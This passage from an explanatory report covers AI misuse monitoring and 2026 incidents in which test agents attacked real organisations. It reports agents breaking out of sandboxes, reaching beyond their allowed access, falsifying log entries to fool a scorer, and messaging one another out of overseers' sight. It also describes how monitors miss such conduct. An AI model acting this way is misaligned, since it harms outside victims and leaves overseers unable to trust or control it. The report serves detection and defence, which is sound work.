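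| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known public jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because it takes the mean score of all tokens. If 50 harmful tokens sit among 900,000 tokens of program code, they make up less than 0.01% of the average. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest. Training an existing design on long prompts was also an option, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

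The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model monitor. But with a false alarm rate of 0.7%, it would wrongly flag 70,000 of every 10 million ordinary coding requests, so a provider could hardly let it block requests on its own. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade with two thresholds. Requests with a very low score pass, those with a very high score raise an alert, and a language model judges the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

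These percentages come from test sets, while Anthropic's refusal rates come from live traffic, so comparing them does not show which company has the better monitor. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### A second stage in the daily example

The first section's example, a service that receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, shows how much such a cascade can help. Suppose the second monitor has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

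| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first monitor | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| After the second monitor | about 94 | about 100 | about 48% |

At five minutes per alert, staff can now review a day's alerts in about 16 hours instead of 840. But the service now misses five harmful requests that the first monitor caught.

The estimate is again optimistic, because the two monitors may make the same mistakes. Operators usually measure the 1% false positive rate on ordinary traffic, but the 10,000 harmless requests that reach the second monitor are far from ordinary. They come from toxicology students, crime novelists and engineers testing their own networks. If the second monitor wrongly flags 10% of them, it produces 1,000 false alerts, and precision falls to about 9%. In the worst case it flags all 10,000, and precision is no better than with the first monitor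 alone. This could happen even with a false positive rate of 1%, because 1% of all traffic is 100,000 requests. The operator should therefore measure the second monitor on requests that the first one has flagged.

The second stage's error rate depends on how selective the first stage is. In Anthropic's live traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused about 1% of that (0.05 / 5.5 ≈ 0.9%), which is close to the rate in the example. But the probe escalated 55 times as large a share of traffic as the example's first monitor, and most of what it escalated was probably easy to clear. A stricter first stage would pass on only the hardest cases, and the second stage would get a larger share of them wrong.

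Monitors that use different information are less likely to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe, which reads the model's internal activations, and a text classifier agreed less closely than scores from two text classifiers, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it remains open whether the pair's scores also differ on harmless requests that resemble misuse, such as a toxicology student's questions about poisons.

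At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, the service would refuse 5,000 requests a day, of which at most 100 could be harmful. Many providers will accept that, because a user who is wrongly refused loses only one answer, but closing an account needs better evidence.

### From single alerts to accounts

An account's history provides some of that evidence. Honest users will sometimes trigger one false alert, but rarely several. If a user sends 50 harmless requests to a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of three or more false alerts is only about one in 50,000. Independence is doubtful here too, because a toxicologist asks similar questions every day and may trigger the same mistake each time. A rule that closes accounts after three alerts would affect such people first.

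The account's owner may also be a victim. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a hacktivist who worked for a month entirely with stolen access keys, so his requests appeared among those of the keys' legitimate owners. In such cases, reviewers have to look for a change in the account's usual behaviour, and the remedy is to replace the key.

Automated alerts and human investigators each find cases that the other misses. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had identified using both methods and banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It then extended its probes to cover behaviour that the analysis had linked to the most dangerous users. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated monitoring with human checks as an open question.

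### Clio: finding patterns across conversations

The methods described so far depend on someone having decided what to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find uses nobody had anticipated. One such use might be 400 accounts each asking for a polite letter telling a pensioner that a payment has failed. Any one of these letters could come from a real pension office, so nothing in it would justify a filter blocking it.

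1. *Summaries.* A model describes each conversation in a few words, such as "draft a letter about a failed pension payment", and leaves out names and other private details. Clio also records simple attributes such as the language and the number of turns.
2. *Clusters.* Another model converts each description into an embedding, and the k-means algorithm groups similar ones. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
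3. *Privacy thresholds.* Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. *Cluster descriptions.* A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details. A further model then checks these summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
5. *Hierarchy.* Clio sorts thousands of clusters under broader headings and displays them on a map, which staff can colour by growth rate or by the share of conversations that other monitors flagged.

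Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it assigned 94% to the right category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the size thresholds and the final privacy check. Only a small number of authorised employees may see the results, which they can trace back to accounts. The audit of 5,000 conversations therefore provides little evidence about the privacy of the runs that lead to bans.

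These runs have exposed coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were an automated spam network. In another, many accounts used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play. A third cluster led to accounts reselling access to the model. Tamkin and colleagues add that simple text matching would have missed several of these operations because they expressed the same meaning in different words.

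Clio can also reveal systematic errors in other monitors. For each cluster, the researchers compared the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged with a separate model's rating of how worrying the conversations were. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). However, the classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, as well as job applications, perhaps because these contain so much personal information. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An engineer reading alerts one by one might dismiss each false alarm as a fluke, and would not see the translations that the classifiers missed.

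Clio is of no use for finding rare and extreme misuse, because a single conversation about a terrible plan does not form a cluster. It also cannot establish what a user intends. Anthropic treats suspicious clusters as leads for staff to check and does not automatically close accounts because of them.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers use the tool to study usage data, and reported that hired testers could not identify any user. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used invented medical conversations on a local copy of the tool to show that all of its privacy layers can fail together. The paper argues that the audit did not rule this out.

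### The espionage campaign of 2025

A provider can begin an investigation with little evidence. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed what it at first called only "suspicious activity". *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into other organisations. Each task looked legitimate when viewed alone, but the sustained attack eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group's software sent several requests per second, far more than a person could type.

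Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation and closed accounts as they found them. They notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved. The list of targets grew to about 30, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated from the volume and timing of requests that the model had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

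By then a handful of intrusions had succeeded. At one technology company, the attackers had used the model to search databases, extract data and sort it by intelligence value. They also appeared to have handed lasting access to other teams. In these cases the notifications mattered more than the bans, because closing an account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network.

The investigators also had to allow for false statements in their own logs. Claude frequently exaggerated its results to the attackers and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that did not work. The provider therefore needs evidence from the victim to confirm a successful break-in that a model reports in the logs.

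Outsiders can check little of this. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that some researchers urged caution because independent validation was limited. Anthropic's account does not name victims or include indicators of compromise (the network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other defenders could search for in their own logs). It also does not specify which monitor raised the alarm or at what threshold, so another provider could not copy the detection. The gap is general, since Bengio and colleagues attribute the growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks to analyses by AI companies.

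### A Russian operation in 2026

The closest later case is in Anthropic's September 2026 report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage used Claude for nearly every part of its work, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking operation.

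CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance. The confirmed damage was still greater than any quantified in the 2025 account. The group stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In all, it used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. As in 2025, the provider stopped the operation only after much of the harm had occurred.

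The published evidence is better this time because Anthropic names the malware and includes indicators of compromise. In July 2026, Microsoft had also described the group's method of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi, which gives part of the account outside support. Anthropic does not say in its account what first drew attention to the group.

Anthropic learned of another case in the same report from an outside tip rather than from its own monitoring. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence in Africa, alerted the company to a propaganda operation run through a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of the content resembled the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic removed the account and then built automated detections based on the account's behaviour, to find similar operations without a tip.

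## Following what AI agents do

A chatbot does harm through text, which a filter can check before the user sees it, but an agent also takes actions. If the insurer lets its assistant look up files, pay claims and browse the web, an ordinary conversation can end in a payment to the wrong account, and a single task may run for hours and take thousands of steps. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents they were testing had targeted real people or organisations on the internet. Their reports describe in unusual detail which records revealed this behaviour and how long it took to discover.

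### Four sources of evidence

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought or the model's reasoning, before they act. These steps are one source of evidence about what an agent does. The others are the tool calls in its trace, the records of the machine and network it runs on, and the logs of the systems it interacts with.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open | Could the agent alter it? |
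|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Plans, doubts and purpose, often before the act | Whether the stated reason is the real one | Yes, because the agent writes it |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent tried, with which arguments, and what came back | Why it did so, and some effects elsewhere | Yes, if it can reach the software that records them |
| Host and network records | Connections, running programs, changes of privilege | The purpose, and usually the content of encrypted traffic | Only after taking over the machine that keeps them |
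| Logs of the systems it touches | The effect, such as a deleted row or a new account | Which agent or task was responsible | Only with high privileges on that system |

If the assistant pays a claim twice, its reasoning may show that the first payment seemed to fail. The tool record should show two calls with the same claim number, and the bank's log should show two payments. If the tool record shows only one call, either something other than the assistant made the second payment or the record is incomplete.

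Agents sometimes tamper with their own records. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of the evaluator METR and Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying agents that had attacked another company. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool a test's automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people. OpenAI says in its technical report on the same attack that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that report when they published, so they do not address the difference.

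The same agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, although it clearly showed what they were up to. This openness helps operators, but it may not last. Anthropic avoids rewarding or penalising a model for its reasoning during training, because doing so could teach the model to hide its real thinking. In spring 2026 the company discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

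### Anthropic's search of its own logs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

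Within a day the reviewers had found three incidents, made up of six runs, among 141,006. The earliest dated from April.

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
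- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the records for the review, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the test software's stop command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and later broke into a third party's machine, changed settings there and read one person's personal information.

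A simple rule that alerts staff when an agent's request to stop fails would probably have drawn attention to this run in January, without anyone having to judge what the agent was thinking.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. According to its September assessment, a scan first picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

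The four incidents comprise only seven runs, so the second stage had to pick out about one transcript in 1.3 million. Finding them again is a modest test of the method, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The first stage might also have filtered out an agent that did damage inside the company's own network without mentioning an outside address. The search is still a far more thorough check for attacks on outsiders than the July review.

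The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem for regulators, because legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and few developers could afford a search on this scale to discover incidents.

### When the reasoning misleads the investigator

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude had repeatedly said so in its reasoning. By September, the company had written that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

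In one of two tests of this explanation, researchers showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but the history of its task led it to explain them away.

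The second method was to rerun the model from chosen points in the transcript with edited evidence, as the insurer's investigator reran the assistant with and without the suspicious passage. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which its reasoning acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route.

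A record showing the company's age made no difference to Opus 4.7, because it already accepted that its target was a real company. It continued to engage the target in roughly two-thirds of reruns. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut that to 23%, and what remained was mostly harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

These reruns start in the middle of a task, after the model has already misbehaved, and other AI models graded most of the results. They are better evidence of what influenced each model than of how often such attacks would happen. The difference between the two models is still useful to an investigator. Clearer limits in the prompt would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 could stop following an instruction it had just obeyed. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last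 thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since.

### What the monitors would have caught

Anthropic also ran its monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. One was the classifier behind "auto mode" in its programming tool, Claude Code. It checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and may try something else. Another was an offline monitor, which processes transcripts after the agent has acted. It uses a language model instructed to look for sabotage and recklessness, then a filter that removes false alarms.

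| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor, with the reasoning | Offline monitor, without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions; probably a miss | Flagged about 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not given |
| Research model | 7% | Caught, because the model remarked on the harm | Missed |

Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor had opposite effects in the last two columns. Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too, and the monitor did much better when it saw only instructions, actions and results. With the research model, only the reasoning revealed the attack. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and raise an alert if either version flags the transcript. This would roughly double the computing required and add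 false alarms, and Anthropic's comparison does not give the false positive rates needed to judge whether that is worthwhile.

The share of blocked actions is also an imperfect measure of protection. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped targeting the real company after a block, so one block at the right moment might have been enough to stop it. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

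The filters that guard Anthropic's public models against misuse for hacking would have stopped all three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens. The prompt, which openly described a hacking exercise, would have triggered them, so they would also have stopped every legitimate run of the same test. This is why Anthropic leaves them off in such tests.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a live classifier for test environments. When an agent aggressively probes its surroundings or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the classifier "reliably" catches the behaviour in these incidents but gives no rate. Before August, the company monitored some dangerous tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

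### An alert from the network

AISI, an institute within the British government, was comparing two simulated networks on which AI agents practise hacking. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, deliberately gave them internet access, and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. On the morning of 28 July, its security team saw in a network record that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

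Staff could tell from the network record that something was wrong, but not what it was. Within minutes, the team running the test began reading the agent's transcript and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Staff ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Reviewing the remaining transcripts took days and involved both automated scans and experts reading by hand. Reviewers found 19 actions beyond the test's scope in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent behind the most serious actions had invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change.

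The hour is a good response time, but the agents had been active since 25 July. AISI points out that its general security monitoring detected them after the fact, and that a monitor built for the test could have intervened sooner. The alert also depended on one agent choosing to use Tor. If it had used an ordinary connection, its traffic might have looked like the software downloads for which AISI had allowed internet access.

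### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. The agents were taking a test in which they had to exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages, and eventually to reach the internet, through an internal server that supplied software packages.

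- *Late May.* An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- *27 June.* A security tool reported agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to the test and to the message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- *5 July.* The package server had failed under the agents' activity. Responders found that agents had obtained administrator rights. They took the server offline, revoked credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew of.
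- *7 July.* The tests resumed. By the next day, agents were on the internet again.
- *11 to 13 July.* Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- *17 July.* OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion there had affected OpenAI's data.
- *19 July.* An alert about unusual calls to the systems that manage identities led OpenAI to stop the tests.
- *20 July.* OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably the intruders.

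The tools had raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but it was not assessed correctly. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

No single company's records were enough to explain the attack. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third party. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

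Reading transcripts one by one would also have understated the problem. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents gave one another assignments, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. An operator has to link traces that share a server, a file or a phrase to see this coordination, as providers link accounts in a distillation campaign.

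Being assigned an unsolved task was another warning sign, and it took less work to check. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An operator who cannot watch every agent closely could start with those that are stuck on a task.

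Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts from its machines, and it detected the intrusion from a combination of several signals. Its staff then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, and now advise other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

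*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, quotes the company as saying that investigators later reconstructed the attack using the attacking agent's own logs, which they recovered from a code sandbox. Few victims can count on an intruder leaving such a record.

### How long detection took

Most of these cases were tests, but the people and organisations the agents targeted were real. None of the cases began with a customer's agent in ordinary use. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use.

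| Event (2026) | Setting | First signal that led to a full response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's machine, January | Test | Staff collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Three Claude models break into three organisations, from April | Test | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Three to four months for the earliest |
| False police tip, July | Evaluations and internal use | Later discovery by Anthropic | 72 days |
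| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems, 11 July: OpenAI's side | Test | Alert on identity systems | Eight days, and one more to make the connection |
| The same attack: Hugging Face's side | Live service | AI sorting of security alerts | Under three days |
| Agents tested by AISI act against outsiders, 25 July | Test | Unusual network traffic | About three days, then an hour to contain |

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the delay for Hugging Face runs from when the agents first extracted its internal data to the last recorded action on 13 July, which came after the security team had cut network access.

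Detection took days when automatic monitoring of machines or networks raised the alarm, and months when somebody first had to decide to look through old transcripts. The six rows are a small sample and include only incidents that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay may well be longer. But the pattern is a reason for operators to connect their logs to alerts rather than rely on searching them later.

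### Watching agents inside the laboratories

Both companies now monitor much more of their own agents' work. OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of agents that its staff use for programming, but had paid less attention to research workloads such as the test that led to the July attack. By October 2026 it had extended this monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

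OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The rule will be disruptive if most severe alerts are false, since each one that takes more than 30 minutes to check interrupts an experiment.

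OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company designed the system with that attack in mind, so this is only weak evidence of how the system would handle a different attack.

Anthropic's offline monitor and its filter send about 50 transcripts a week to human reviewers, according to ai.rud.is (2026), which examines the company's August risk report. Reviewers can read that many carefully. At the time, the monitor did not cover all use of agents within the company, but Anthropic has since extended it to nearly all internal use.

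GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that outsiders cannot yet tell how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's system works. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm they want to catch. Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but not how often they pass the later filter and reach a human reviewer. If, for example, the monitor flagged 90% of synthetic attacks, the filter kept 60% of those and reviewers recognised 80% of what they saw, the whole process would catch only 43%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported, but this is reassuring only if employees also notice cases that aren't obvious.

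GovAI wants companies to publish the rate at each of these steps, what share of each kind of use they monitor, and how long they take to detect an attack. The rates would mean little unless the synthetic attacks resembled real ones.

### When a safeguard fails unnoticed

A monitor that has stopped working raises no alerts, so nothing appears to be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure in a deployed system. For several weeks, contractors could use Anthropic's models through a route where the bioweapon filters blocked nothing. Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, was available there for about two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, so nearly all of the exposure happened before anyone knew about it.

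An operator can catch this kind of failure from outside by sending a test request through every route to the model, perhaps once an hour. The request is harmless, but the filter is designed to flag it, and staff are alerted if no flag comes back. OpenAI is adding automatic probes of this kind to its research systems, along with tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task would involve touching.

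The people who review alerts can also make mistakes. Anthropic's monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, for example because a model could earn a reward by cheating, but reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in training longer. After 99 false alarms in a row, a reviewer is likely to doubt the next alert, so operators should mix known true cases into the queue and measure how many the reviewers recognise. More generally, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage, and SecurityWeek reports that agents weakened monitoring in two internal incidents.

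### The federal practices and the victims

The *Key Practices* that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 closely fit Anthropic's case. They warn about misconfigurations like the open connection at Irregular. They also recommend a monitored gateway, where a rule that no traffic should leave a sealed test could have raised an alert at the first connection.

This advice is for organisations that train or test powerful agents. In the title of its article on the practices, TechRadar asks what they offer the victims, which is a reasonable question given the summer's cases. A company attacked by an agent cannot see the agent's reasoning or tool calls. It has only its own logs, and in Anthropic's incidents two organisations with such logs noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

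Better monitoring at the laboratories would still have helped those two, because stopping an agent at its source protects every possible target. Such monitoring doesn't help against an agent whose operator is hostile or doesn't monitor it. Ordinary precautions protected some of the intended victims. The package registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and in AISI's case a member of the public who suspected that a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for opening such files.

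## What monitoring cannot see

Improving a detector helps only when it receives the text and the text shows signs of harm. Much AI use takes place where no outsider can observe it, and some harmful projects look innocent even to someone who reads the full text.

### Use that sends nothing back

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without sending its developer any prompts, outputs or alerts, and the developer cannot recall the copy. This privacy can help defenders, as it did when Hugging Face's staff studied the July attack. Attackers get the same privacy, often with fewer safeguards. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) note in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that less capable open models often have weaker training to refuse harmful requests, and that users can weaken those refusals further with additional training.

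An honest company that runs an open-weight model can still log everything, and it can observe more than it could with a rented model. But no supplier would notice if the company, or somebody inside it, misused the model.

Three other arrangements withhold content by design. A model may run on the user's own phone or laptop. In confidential computing, the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area, so even the machine's administrators cannot read it. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider handles a request as usual, then discards the prompt and the answer.

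| Kind of use | Who can read the content | What metadata remains |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open-weight model | The user | Download counts at the site that offers the model; on rented machines, the host's records of load, traffic and payment |
| Model on a phone or laptop | The user | Installations, update checks and any crash reports that the app sends |
| Confidential computing | Software inside the protected area | Account, times, size of the encrypted messages, computing time |
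| Zero-retention contract | The provider's software, while it handles the request | Account, billing, usage counts, often the filters' verdicts |

By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs it uses to look for abuse. Approved customers can opt out, but OpenAI still keeps any image its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Under similar agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store content where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse.

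Under zero retention, both companies' filters still check each request as it arrives. The provider mainly loses the history, so it cannot compare a request with earlier ones or run an improved classifier over past traffic. Confidential computing also allows filters, because a filter can run inside the protected area and send out only its verdict.

Metadata reveal volume and coordination well. An operator could have noticed the espionage group's request rate and the distillers' shared payment methods without reading any of their prompts. But someone who asks twelve careful questions in a month leaves metadata that look like any other customer's.

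### Intent and divided projects

Suppose 1,000 people a month ask an insurer's AI assistant how the company checks a change of bank details, and one of them is a thief. If they all use the same words, a detector that reads only the words must flag all of them or none, so its precision can't exceed 0.1%. To do better, the insurer needs facts from outside the conversation, such as a login from a new device an hour earlier.

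Even investigators who can review a whole account may not be able to tell what a user intends. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which users had tried to hide the purpose of their biological research. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company blocked accounts whose use "could support" the development of biological weapons. The cautious wording fits the evidence, since hiding a purpose is suspicious but doesn't reveal what the purpose was.

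A user can also divide a harmful project so that no single provider receives a harmful request. Jones and colleagues observe that many such projects combine difficult parts that are harmless in themselves with easy parts that are harmful. A capable, well-guarded model can do the difficult parts, and a weaker model with poor safeguards can do the harmful ones. In their experiments, such combinations generally succeeded much more often than either model alone. The exact rates are uncertain, partly because another model judged many of the results, but they matter less for monitoring than the fact that the capable model never produced anything harmful. Even a perfect monitor on its outputs would have had nothing to flag.

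If the second model runs on the user's own computer, nobody else has a record of the harmful part. If both models belong to commercial providers, each provider has records only for its own model and no particular reason to look for the rest.

Filters should not be expected to solve the problem, because harmless help is also available from textbooks and colleagues, and a provider can hardly refuse to write ordinary software because a few customers might later alter it. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test models in combination and keep testing after release, because any new model could make a new combination possible. A model's contribution to misuse can therefore grow while the model, its users' requests and every drift statistic stay the same.

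### Traffic that no monitor checks

Monitoring may also exist but not run. The contractors mentioned in the previous section, who obtained an unauthorised key to Anthropic's models, exploited a flaw in platforms where outside workers talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a far larger failure on the same platforms, which The Next Web describes in detail.

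From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have caught, so reviewers received no alerts and had no record of what they had missed. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, many without adequate screening. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not address the platforms as a source of risk.

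Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. One of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, went through everything the workers had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which workers deliberately try to get harmful answers.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62 in the last group and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, thezvi (2026) doubts the general assumption that short conversations carry little risk, since somebody who lacks only one piece of knowledge might get it in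 one conversation. Both think the discovery suggests there may be other gaps like it.

Monitoring can also miss incidents because it covers only part of the traffic. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic at the time monitored all the outputs of some internal agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and 0.02% of the rest. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage. A monitor that samples whole runs at that rate has about a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven runs involved. If it samples single requests instead, it has about a 45% chance of including at least one from a run of 300 requests, though the sampled request may be harmless.

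In another case that rud.is takes from the report, no monitor covered the agents. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

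### What a clean sample proves

An operator who can't review everything may read a random sample and find no misuse. How much this proves depends on the size of the sample. If a share p of all conversations is misuse, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

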